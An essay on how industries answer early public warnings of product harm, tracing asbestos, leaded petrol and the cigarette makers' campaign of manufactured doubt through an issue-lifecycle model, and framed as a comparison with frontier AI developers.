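# How Industries Respond to Early Public Warnings About Product Harms, and Whether AI Developers Respond the Same Way

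## What an early warning is, and how an industry can answer it

When someone first warns in public that a product is dangerous, its makers and users can usually choose how to respond. The evidence tends to be thin, the product already earns money or makes life easier, and nobody has yet forced a decision. Some firms ignore the claim, some fight it and a few change the product. Users can respond in any of these ways too. Makers of petrol additives, cigarettes, pesticides and cars all faced such warnings in the twentieth century. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face them now. Critics warn that their models harm users and society. Some also warn of catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the possibility of mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by AI systems or their misuse.

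Decades can pass between a warning and a settled response. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen case studies of hazards, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, jagged particles and injured people where it hung in the air of a workroom. In 1906 a doctor named Murray told a British government inquiry about a patient who said that ten people were working in the carding room when he started there and that he was the only one still alive. Murray added that he had only the man's word for it. The collection also cites a French inspector's report from the same year of some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. By then, according to the agency,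 asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

### The terms

An early warning is a public claim that a product causes or will cause serious harm, made before people generally accept that the harm is real. The warner, the person or group who makes the claim, may work inside or outside the industry. For example, Deane was a government inspector, and Murray was a doctor who described one patient's case.

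The European Environment Agency used a stricter test and asked contributors for the first "credible scientific" warning. Slides on the agency's second volume from CHE (2013), a health and environment network, use "plausible" instead. People at the time may not have been able to judge whether a warning met either standard, as Murray's caveat shows. The definition above doesn't require credibility, so it includes weak and mistaken warnings.

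A false alarm is a warning that led to action and later proved unfounded or greatly exaggerated. The agency's editors wanted to include a few in their collection and invited people from industry to propose them. They also looked at an American publication with some 25 supposed examples, but the people who had recommended it declined to put forward even its strongest half dozen. In the end, all fourteen cases concerned hazards that governments had once thought harmless. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the editors chose their cases from well-known hazards, and most authors had taken part in the events they described. Readers can learn from such a collection how governments and firms treated warnings that turned out to be right, but they can't use it to estimate how often warnings are right, which a firm would want to know when it hears one.

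The affected industry consists of the firms that make or sell the product. Users are the people who buy it or depend on it, such as smokers, drivers, farmers and people who talk to chatbots. Kanger and Schot (2016), in *User-made Immobilities*, studied how the car took over American transport and gave users five roles, among them consumer, citizen and "legitimator", someone who helps make the product socially acceptable. Drivers who write to a senator in defence of large cars are acting as citizens. It can be hard to tell whether such letters are the users' response or the industry's, because an industry may organise them. American carmakers, for example, set up the Coalition for Vehicle Choice, which ran letter-writing campaigns against stricter fuel economy standards.

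A warning also differs from a disaster that proves it, and an early warning needs no such event. Deane based hers on a microscopic examination and reports of injury, and the deaths that confirmed it came later. Much of the vocabulary in this area, however, refers to events. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several such terms: a "warning shot" is a global catastrophe that raises concern about worse ones, a "trigger event" is a shocking and well-publicised incident that makes the public recognise a problem, and a "fire alarm" is whatever makes everyone aware that action is due and socially acceptable.

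AI Impacts' examples, not all of which its researchers checked closely, also suggest that an event can change policy without proving anyone's claim. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced the tightening of American safety regulation. AI Impacts also lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody and had little to do with crops, among the events behind rising European opposition to genetically modified organisms in the late 1990s. So when an industry changes course after an incident, we have to ask whether the incident supported the original warning or only made it harder to ignore.

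### The possible responses

Most of the examples below come from *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, a 2014 paper by Caetano Penna and Frank Geels, who study how industries change their technology. It covers the "Big Three" (General Motors, Ford and Chrysler) over those 33 years.

- Silence: between 1979 and 1988 the carmakers took no interest in climate change, although scientists and a few senators were already discussing it.
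- Denial: the industry long denied that the design of a car had any influence on road deaths, as Geels and Penna (2015), in *Societal problems and industry reorientation*, found.
- Attack on the warner: the Global Climate Coalition, which the Big Three founded in 1989 with some forty other companies, accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of downplaying uncertainties.
- Contesting the evidence: the same coalition disputed the science of global warming itself.
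- Voluntary measures, which are steps a firm takes without legal compulsion, sometimes in order to avoid compulsion: in 1993 the Big Three joined a research partnership with the federal government to develop a car that would travel 80 miles on a gallon, and in exchange secured a moratorium on increases in fuel economy standards.
- Opposition to binding rules, which are laws or regulations that carry penalties: General Motors led a lawsuit against California's requirement that carmakers sell a share of zero-emission vehicles.
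- Withdrawal or redesign: European supermarkets removed genetically modified products after campaigners put pressure on them.

These responses overlap. Geels and Penna list the usual ways a firm plays a problem down without flatly denying it, such as saying that other matters are more urgent, that the causes are uncertain, that the critics are uninformed or irrational, or that the situation is natural or inevitable. Contesting the evidence also covers very different conduct. A firm that questioned Murray's story in 1906 would have had a fair objection, which Murray had raised himself. But a firm can also manufacture doubt, which means paying for work that makes evidence of harm look weaker or less settled than it is. Telling the two apart normally requires knowing what the firm believed in private, and outsiders rarely learn that at the time.

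Voluntary measures raise a similar difficulty. Penna and Geels borrow a distinction between symbolic action, which tries to change how people see an issue, and substantive action, which spends money and effort on the problem itself. They first treated new technology as substantive, but found that carmakers also used it for show. Companies displayed prototypes, promised to sell them within five or ten years, missed the date and announced a later one. Penna and Geels advise policymakers not to take a company's stated commitment or the research programme behind it as proof that no further policy is needed. That advice seems right for the carmakers, given their record of missed promises. Other voluntary measures may be sincere, but an outsider may need years to find out.

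One firm can give several of these answers at once. General Motors is the clearest case, and a single label such as "denier" or "reformer" would leave out most of what it did. In 1990 it showed a battery-electric prototype, the Impact, mainly to prove that it could still innovate. The publicity was so good that the company announced it would sell the car and set up a programme with 400 people and $300 million. California's air regulator took the announcement as a sign that battery cars were nearly ready, which helped lead it to issue its zero-emission requirement the same year, with a fine of $5,000 for each vehicle that fell short. The regulator was concerned with local air pollution at that point and considered climate only later. General Motors meanwhile belonged to the coalition that disputed climate science. In 1992 it cut the electric car to a $32 million demonstration, and it then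 joined Ford and Chrysler in lobbying against the zero-emission requirement. In 1996 the regulator dropped the sales requirements for 1998 to 2002.

### The issue lifecycle

Penna and Geels (2012), in *Multi-dimensional struggles in the greening of industry*, provide the chronological order that the list lacks. In their issue lifecycle model, public pressure over a problem and an industry's responses to it develop together in five phases. Pressure comes first from activists, then the wider public, specialist policymakers, leading politicians and finally buyers. The table follows the version in their study of carmakers and climate change.

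| Phase | Pressure on the industry | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neglect | Activists voice concern. Causes and consequences are uncertain, and the market exerts no pressure. | Firms fail to recognise the problem or play it down. They develop no technology to deal with it. |
| 2. Defence by an industry front | A social movement gets the issue onto the public agenda. Policymakers express concern and set up committees. Outside firms start work on alternatives. | Rival firms act together, usually through an association, to contest the claims and lobby. They may make small improvements to the existing product. |
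| 3. Political debate and private exploration | Officials and legislators hold formal hearings and investigations. A few buyers with moral motives choose alternatives. | Firms argue that voluntary measures make rules unnecessary, or stress cost and complexity. In public they present radical alternatives as unworkable, and in private they may explore them. |
| 4. Contested legislation and diversification | Politicians may pass laws that change the economics of the industry, and agencies enforce them. | Firms and associations fight the laws. Individual firms also invest in alternatives, and some ask for tougher rules to raise their rivals' costs. The front begins to crack. |
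| 5. Reorientation | Mainstream buyers change their preferences, or regulation changes the market. | Firms move to the new technology and make the problem part of their mission. |

In the first three phases, firms face mostly social and political pressure, and they respond mainly with argument and lobbying. From phase 4, the pressure affects their sales and costs. On this account, firms resist change early on largely because their factories, skills and beliefs all suit the existing product.

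The American carmakers' response to climate change fits the table fairly well until about 2005. Penna and Geels divided the history into periods by counting newspaper headlines, entries in the Congressional Record, articles in a trade paper and patents, and looking for breaks in the series. Silence lasted until 1988, when a Senate hearing on global warming drew wide coverage. The Global Climate Coalition was formed within a year, and the companies concentrated on better fuel injection and on cars that could burn ethanol, which both kept the combustion engine. By the late 1990s, outright denial had begun to threaten the companies' reputations. Ford left the coalition in 1999, and General Motors and Chrysler left in 2000. They now accepted that climate change was a problem but still opposed fuel economy standards, citing their voluntary research on fuel cells as a reason not to regulate.

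The issue stalled after 2005, and Penna and Geels put both 2005–2009 and 2009–2012 at "phase 3½". Public attention rose sharply and then fell with the financial crisis, the new federal rules were not radical, and hybrid and electric cars stayed at 2 to 3 per cent of sales. The companies also could not tell whether batteries, fuel cells, hybrids or biofuels would win, so they researched all four without committing to any.

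Penna and Geels present the phases as an ideal type, a simplified pattern to compare with real cases, which they do not expect to match it perfectly. They draw on *A typology of issue evolution* (Bigelow, Fahey and Mahon, 1993) for the ways an issue can depart from the pattern. An issue can halt when pressure weakens and the industry resists harder. It can skip phases under intense outside pressure. It can also move in cycles, backwards and forwards, as the two sides gain and lose strength. Between 1943 and 1985, the issue of air pollution from American cars followed the first three phases, then halted as public pressure fell, other issues competed for attention and few buyers came to care. The carmakers kept what Penna and Geels call a "culture of resistance", and regarded environmentalism as something outsiders had imposed and customers had not asked for. The issue of car safety moved in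 cycles, and the industry made comprehensive changes only in the late 1980s, once buyers wanted safer cars.

These three studies give the model limited support because they all concern the same industry in the same country, and Penna and Geels chose the United States for the climate study partly because they expected an unusual amount of conflict there. Sorting a period into a phase also takes considerable judgment. The years from 1988 to 1997 included a radical Californian law, the involvement of two presidents and an electric car from General Motors, all of which belong in phase 4. Penna and Geels still call the period phase 2, for sensible reasons. The law was about smog, the presidents' programmes helped the industry front, and General Motors built the car for its reputation. But a model that allows this many exceptions is hard to refute, and it is better for describing where an industry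 stands than for forecasting what the industry will do next.

It also gives users only a small role until late, when they appear as buyers, whereas Kanger and Schot found them important throughout the rise of the car. And it begins with established firms that have a market to defend and warners outside those firms, so a warning that comes before a product has spread, or from the people who make it, has no obvious place in phase 1.

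## Leaded petrol: a warning given before the product spread

Scientists warned the makers of leaded petrol about its dangers in 1922, the year before it went on sale. It had no customers yet, so abandoning it would have cost far less than it did later.

Engineers at General Motors wanted to get more work out of petrol. An engine wastes less fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark lights it. But with ordinary American petrol, higher compression made the engine "knock". The mixture burned far too fast, which made a noise that worried drivers and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, described the search for a cure in a speech printed in the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Iodine and aniline stopped the knock,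 but nobody could supply enough of either. His team then worked through the elements systematically and tried lead almost as a last resort. Tetraethyl lead, a compound that dissolves in petrol, worked at about one part in 1,300.

The additive was also cheap. A penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the laboratory work, calculated that it could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. It gave drivers more power and let General Motors build the bigger, faster cars with which it hoped to overtake Ford. The fuel was sold as "Ethyl", and a 1927 advertisement reproduced in *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) lists its benefits without mentioning lead, so many drivers may not have known the fuel contained it.

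Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. It often made printers and painters ill, and Alice Hamilton, a physician who later taught at Harvard, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a study of workers in Illinois. Lead also builds up in the body, so repeated small doses can become harmful. But nobody knew whether exhaust fumes would expose ordinary people to enough lead to harm them.

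In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the Public Health Service that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The official who would have tested the additive objected that experiments might take a year, and proposed relying on the industry's own data. In December Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

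General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust. Rosner and Markowitz traced how the contract changed. The first version, from September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 the company gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked for and got the right to approve manuscripts. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on car exhaust, had turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

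### The deaths at Bayway

The public controversy began only after five workers died and 35 became severely ill in the last week of October 1924 at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, where 49 people made the additive. Some grew violent, and some snatched at insects that weren't there. One supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Midgley blamed workers who ignored instructions, and he washed his hands in the additive in front of journalists to show that it was safe. Rosner and Markowitz point out that he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

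According to an internal DuPont history from 1936, which Kovarik quotes, DuPont, General Motors and Standard Oil already knew how hazardous the additive was. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway a month before the deaths found its precautions "grossly inadequate". This is good evidence that the companies misled the public about the danger to workers. It doesn't show that they privately believed exhaust fumes were poisoning the public, which was a much harder question.

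Henderson now warned the newspapers that tetraethyl lead was among the most dangerous things in the country. According to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, he at first mistakenly thought the public would come into contact with the additive at full strength. The companies could fairly answer that filling stations sold it heavily diluted, but that answer didn't settle what would happen when millions of cars burned it.

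The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets seemed remote. Hamilton and other scientists criticised its animal experiments, in which staff had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, while New York State banned only the concentrated fluid.

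On 5 May 1925 the makers themselves stopped distributing the additive. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) calls this a masterful piece of public relations. It may have been, but it also stopped production for more than nine months, and it is hard to find another early response in this case that cost the companies as much.

### The conference of May 1925

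More than a hundred people met in Washington on 20 May, at Cumming's invitation, to decide whether leaded petrol was a public health question. Cumming told them that no federal law would let his service control the additive even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have that power if petrol were a food.

The companies argued that the country needed the additive. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, said that civilisation depended on motor fuel and that a discovery that saved petroleum was an "apparent gift of God". This argument had some basis, since the US Geological Survey expected oil to run short. DuPont's manager compared the additive with explosives, which his company had learned to make safely, and reported that no one had shown symptoms at its redesigned plant since March. Midgley again blamed careless men for the poisonings.

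They could also point to two years of sales without a confirmed case of poisoning among drivers. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, argued that this was long enough for some cases to have appeared. His audience didn't know that he was a consultant to Ethyl. But Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, agreed that statistics from large cities gave a health commissioner no grounds for a ban.

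The critics answered that nobody had looked properly for harm. Hamilton said that lead acts slowly and usually produces no striking symptoms. Henderson described hatters in Danbury, Connecticut, whose hands shook so badly from mercury that they couldn't lift a glass of water, and whose doctors still failed to recognise the cause. Grace Burnham, who directed the Workers' Health Bureau, which campaigned for safer workplaces, had heard of only 30 medical examinations among the tens of thousands of people who handled the fuel. These objections still seem right because they weakened the companies' best evidence, although they did not show that exhaust had harmed anyone.

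Henderson also estimated how much lead people would breathe in. Car exhaust contained about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide, and he had already measured the carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000. Someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of that air over ten hours would take in roughly half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. His calculation assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, though he acknowledged that some would stick in the silencer. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year. Aub wasn't certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it wouldn't before sales resumed.

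Hamilton accepted that a factory might control the hazard. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She urged the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done in wartime after a solvent used on aeroplanes killed 12 workers.

Midgley had told chemists a month earlier that no other known material would stop engine knock. Kovarik shows that this was false. General Motors had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, other countries used it routinely, and Standard Oil sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. It is less clear whether these fuels could have replaced lead nationwide at a similar price. Kettering conceded in his speech that alcohols and benzene-like compounds stopped the knock, and claimed only that most American petrol could not be made to do the same.

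### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, gave the companies their longest-lasting argument. Kettering had hired him in 1924 to deal with the poisonings at the General Motors plant in Dayton. Kehoe told the conference that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later used the name "Kehoe rule" for the principle that the additive stays in use until someone shows it is harmful.

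Aub wanted the opposite rule, and so did the medical director of the New York hospital that had treated the Bayway survivors. Hayhurst gave the best reason against it in a private letter, writing that the same reasoning would rule out petrol and countless other hazards of modern life. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that a product can never hurt anyone, but Burnham made the more practical request that sales be suspended until a long study of people who worked around exhaust fumes was finished.

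Kehoe's rule favoured the companies in several ways, though it sounds even-handed. Critics could prove slow poisoning only after people had breathed the fumes for years, so the product had to spread before anyone could meet the test. Nobody had said how much evidence would be enough, and no law bound Ethyl to keep its promise. Nriagu, drawing on Loeb, explains that the company benefited whether or not the fumes were harmful. If they were harmless, it had been right to sell the fuel, and if not, the public would bear the harm during the long wait for proof. Nriagu compares this with the cigarette makers' later defence, but notes that few people chose to breathe exhaust.

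The critics won an independent inquiry. The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, to pay them only from public funds and to have them report by January if possible. Hamilton was pleased that university scientists, rather than the manufacturers, would now judge the product. But the deadline limited what the experts could find out. They studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, similar men who didn't, and workers from two factories with heavy lead dust. Some of the men showed changes in their red blood cells, but none of those who used the fuel had obvious lead poisoning.

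In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It urged the Surgeon General to seek money from Congress to continue the research, but this never happened. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further studies, and the Public Health Service agreed. The issue then moved backwards through the lifecycle that Penna and Geels describe. Cities had banned the fuel within two years of its launch, but public pressure now faded for about four decades.

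Kehoe ran most of the research in those decades. He was medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory for him and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He claimed that lead in the body was natural, that the body could get rid of it, that it did no harm below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, and doctors used that figure to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. He himself wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Because there was so little independent research, critics could hardly produce the proof that his rule required.

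The claim that lead was natural went back to the 1925 conference. Kehoe had tested unemployed men in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol, and found that they excreted as much lead as people who worked with the additive. He concluded that such amounts didn't matter. Aub replied that his own laboratory found no lead in normal people. Even Frederick Flinn, who was studying the additive for Ethyl, objected to Kehoe's result. Kehoe had results for only ten of the Columbus men. Nobody could give a better answer until someone could reliably measure very small amounts of lead.

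### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident, while trying to work out the age of the Earth from meteorites, in which uranium slowly decays into lead. Lead from the air, the water, his clothes and even his hair kept getting into his samples, and he needed strict controls against contamination before he could trust his measurements. A photograph from 1957, printed with Smith's *Getting the lead out* (2015), shows him redistilling a commercial chemical because he doubted its purity.

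With these controls, he found that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount. He also estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*. If he was right, Kehoe's comparison groups had never been free of industrial lead, and their "normal" levels already included contamination.

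Patterson went further and wrote that the average American suffered "severe chronic lead insult". His measurements supported this claim less directly because they showed how much lead people carried, not what it did to them. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish its conclusions. Both men testified at a Senate hearing in 1966. Kehoe maintained that his research had settled the matter, and Patterson attacked health agencies for working with the industry they were meant to judge.

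Patterson lost his research funding, and he nearly lost his job when members of Caltech's board who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to dismiss him. With support from other funders, he later showed that recent layers of Arctic ice and ocean sediment held far more lead than layers from before the industrial revolution. The evidence of harm at low doses came largely from others, especially the paediatrician Herbert Needleman. He found that long exposure to small amounts of lead could damage children's brains even when they showed no obvious signs of poisoning, as PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead* recounts.

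By the early 1970s, American cars were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, over five times the amount that had worried Aub. General Motors and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, and about a decade later carmakers began building cars that ran on unleaded petrol. In 1976 a federal court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's restrictions on lead. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, 64 years after Clark's private letter and 62 years after Henderson's warnings in the newspapers. It was off the European market by 2000, but most developing countries were still phasing it out when Kovarik wrote in 2005.

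## Cigarettes: a joint campaign against the evidence

Kehoe's laboratory did most of the research on leaded petrol, so for decades few people could contradict him. The cigarette makers never had that advantage, because by the time they acted together, at the end of 1953, independent researchers had published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer.

### The evidence up to 1953

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others blamed tarred roads, exhaust fumes or tobacco. A few small studies linked the disease to tobacco. In Germany in 1939, for example, a researcher named Müller found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer, compared with 14 among 86 healthy men.

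*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a much larger case-control study, a design that compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Between April 1948 and October 1949, interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in twenty London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. The study counted anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

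Nearly all the men smoked, so the comparison depended on the few who didn't. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. That is about 324 smokers for every non-smoker in the cancer group and 23 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of 14. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that researchers in 1950 didn't yet have this method, and considers the result too high to dismiss as bias. Heavy smoking was also more common among the smokers with lung cancer, 26 per cent of whom had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the other smokers.

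Doll and Hill looked hard for ways they could be wrong. They had hoped to keep the diagnosis from the interviewers but failed in nearly every case. (In the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, a historian later testified, wrongly, that they had succeeded.) Interviewers might therefore have exaggerated how much the cancer patients smoked. But hospitals had wrongly suspected lung cancer in 209 other patients, and the smoking habits the interviewers recorded for them matched those of people with other illnesses. Biased interviewers would have made these patients look like heavy smokers too.

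Doll and Hill also asked whether something else might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later, and couldn't think of anything that would. They reported two results that didn't fit well: the cancer patients said they inhaled slightly less often than the others, and lung cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption. They still concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer.

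Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a well-known surgeon in St Louis, had published similar results from America a few months earlier. Of their 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3 per cent were non-smokers and 51.2 per cent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. They estimated that 14.6 per cent of other hospital patients of the same ages were non-smokers and 19.1 per cent smoked more than 20 a day. The *British Medical Journal* editorial *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950) called smoking the most likely of the suspected causes.

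Both studies relied on sick people's memories, so Doll and Hill next recorded the smoking habits of some 40,000 British doctors and waited to see who became ill. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 24 times the rate of non-smokers. But the first results did not come out until 1954, after the companies had decided how to respond.

An experiment on mice alarmed the public in late 1953. Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger collected tar from a machine that smoked cigarettes and painted it on the animals' backs. After an average of 71 weeks, about half of the mice had developed tumours, many of them cancers. Graham told TIME's *Medicine* column that this proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke could produce cancer. He was right about mouse skin, but a mouse's back covered in concentrated tar is a poor model of a human lung. The experiment mattered mainly because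 it gave a biological reason to believe the studies of patients, which were much better evidence about people.

### The companies act together

Each company had long answered worries about smoking in its own advertisements. In 1947 Philip Morris claimed to have scientific proof that its cigarettes irritated the nose and throat far less than other leading brands. Another company advertised that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette. These claims may have won customers from rivals, but they also reminded people that smoking might be bad for them.

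In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, privately reviewed the published research for the company. He wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Liggett & Myers stayed away. The next day they consulted John Hill of Hill and Knowlton, one of the country's leading public relations agencies. The firm's notes record that the executives wanted a "pro-cigarette" campaign, expected it to last for years, and saw no sound scientific basis for the charges against their product. They may have believed this or just wanted their new advisers to believe it. Teague's review shows that someone in the industry knew the charges had a sound scientific basis, but not what each man at the Plaza thought.

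Hill persuaded the cigarette companies to change their plan and support science instead of shunning it, using research to spread doubt, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. An advertising campaign would have looked self-interested, but a research programme could make the companies look responsible while they went on selling cigarettes.

The companies announced the programme on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said that scientists didn't regard the mouse experiments as conclusive, that lung cancer had many possible causes, that authorities disagreed about them, and that nobody had proved smoking was one. They called their interest in people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research into "all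 phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of high standing and with advisers from outside the industry.

Some of this was fair in January 1954, when experts still disagreed and the mouse experiment was inconclusive about people. But the companies gave the stronger, statistical evidence only a sentence or two, saying that the statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. Doll and Hill had tested something close to this and found that smoking habits hardly differed among patients with heart disease, stomach complaints, other lung diseases and other cancers. Only the lung cancer patients stood out. The companies also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", which went well beyond calling the question open.

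### What the research committee did

The committee hired Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director. He was a respected geneticist who thought heredity largely explained cancer. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, which supported research favourable to sugar. A Hill and Knowlton employee ran the committee's office.

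The committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants to university scientists, many of whom did competent work. Much of the money went to basic research on cancer, heredity and other possible causes of disease. This research was worth doing, but it couldn't show whether cigarettes made people ill. Relatively little money went to that question, which the companies had promised to investigate.

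Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and universities. A scientist who took a grant could help the companies without lying. The companies could cite the grant as evidence that they took the problem seriously, and any finding about another cause as evidence that the matter was complicated.

"Doubt is our product", executives at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo. They explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public had already absorbed, and that it would establish a controversy. The memo is strong evidence of one company's marketing plans five years after the Surgeon General had endorsed the case against smoking, but weaker evidence of what the companies intended in 1954. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, provided a closer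 link to 1954 when he looked back in 1972 on nearly twenty years of a single strategy. He described part of it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

### How manufactured doubt works

A company that wants to create doubt about whether its product is harmful begins by praising science. It says the question is serious and needs more research, and it funds some. This is hard to criticise, because more research usually is needed. But the company keeps selling the product in the meantime, so calling for patience has the same practical effect as claiming the product is safe.

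The industry also demanded a kind of proof that critics couldn't provide. The most direct proof that smoking causes lung cancer would be an experiment that made randomly chosen people smoke for decades, which would be unethical. The industry's spokesmen dismissed studies of smokers as showing only a "statistical association" and said that no animal had developed human-type lung cancer from being made to smoke. When researchers reported such cancers in dogs in 1970, TIME's *Medicine* column noted the industry's earlier objection, but the companies didn't accept the dogs as proof either. In the 1980s their representatives were still learning to say that statistics could never establish a cause. Kehoe's rule had also required proof, but the cigarette makers had to keep explaining why each new piece of evidence didn't count.

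Le Menestrel and Rode point out in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that scientists have no agreed rule for how confident someone should be before acting. The choice is partly ethical and political, and a company can exploit this by presenting its own very high standard as the scientific one. In *How the tobacco industry shaped (and continues to shape) the way scientists think about evidence*, Glantz (2011) writes that the industry's public relations experts have had a lasting influence on what people accept as proof.

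Paying for research on other causes changes how the evidence as a whole looks, without any fraud. Le Menestrel and Rode explain that people often judge a hazard by counting the studies for and against it, so a rich company can affect the count by choosing which studies to fund. It can then publish the results of friendly conferences, which other authors cite although no independent scientist has reviewed them. The European Environment Agency's second volume adds that such work is expensive, so public health groups can rarely match it.

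Finally, the company keeps the dispute in the news. Hill and Knowlton gave journalists the names and views of sceptical scientists, and reporters who wanted to be fair would quote one scientist from each side. Readers could easily think experts were evenly divided long after most experts had reached the same conclusion.

None of these steps is dishonest on its face. A useful test of sincerity is whether sceptics change their position when the evidence comes in. Doll and Hill initially expected to find that road tar and exhaust fumes were to blame. Danish cancer experts had dismissed the idea that smoking was the cause, but TIME reported in 1953 that they had reversed their position after gathering more data. The cigarette companies paid for research for more than forty years, and most of them still publicly denied that smoking had been shown to cause cancer.

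### Smokers and their doctors

When Graham saw the final draft of his 1950 paper with Wynder, he reportedly warned Wynder that smokers wouldn't like the message. Thun writes that most doctors and scientists smoked and were as unreceptive as the general public. Graham's senior associate puffed on a cigarette while telling colleagues that smoking didn't cause lung cancer. Graham, a heavy smoker and at first a sceptic, gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer six years later. Much of the resistance of the early 1950s came before the companies' campaign, so the companies can't have caused all of it.

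The psychologist Leon Festinger used smokers as an example in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). He argued that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with their behaviour, and often change the belief if the behaviour is hard to change. He cited a Minnesota poll from early 1954 that asked whether the link between smoking and lung cancer was proven. About 29 per cent of non-smokers thought it was, compared with 20 per cent of light smokers, 16 per cent of moderate smokers and 7 per cent of heavy smokers.

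Festinger's theory predicts this pattern, but there are other explanations. People who found the evidence convincing may have cut down or stopped, which would leave a larger share of doubters among the heavy smokers. The poll also came soon after the Frank Statement, which the companies had addressed to smokers. And more than half of the non-smokers, who had no habit to defend, said the link wasn't proven, which a careful person could say in good faith in early 1954. Belief did vary with smoking, and wishful thinking probably explains some of the difference, but we can't tell from the poll how much.

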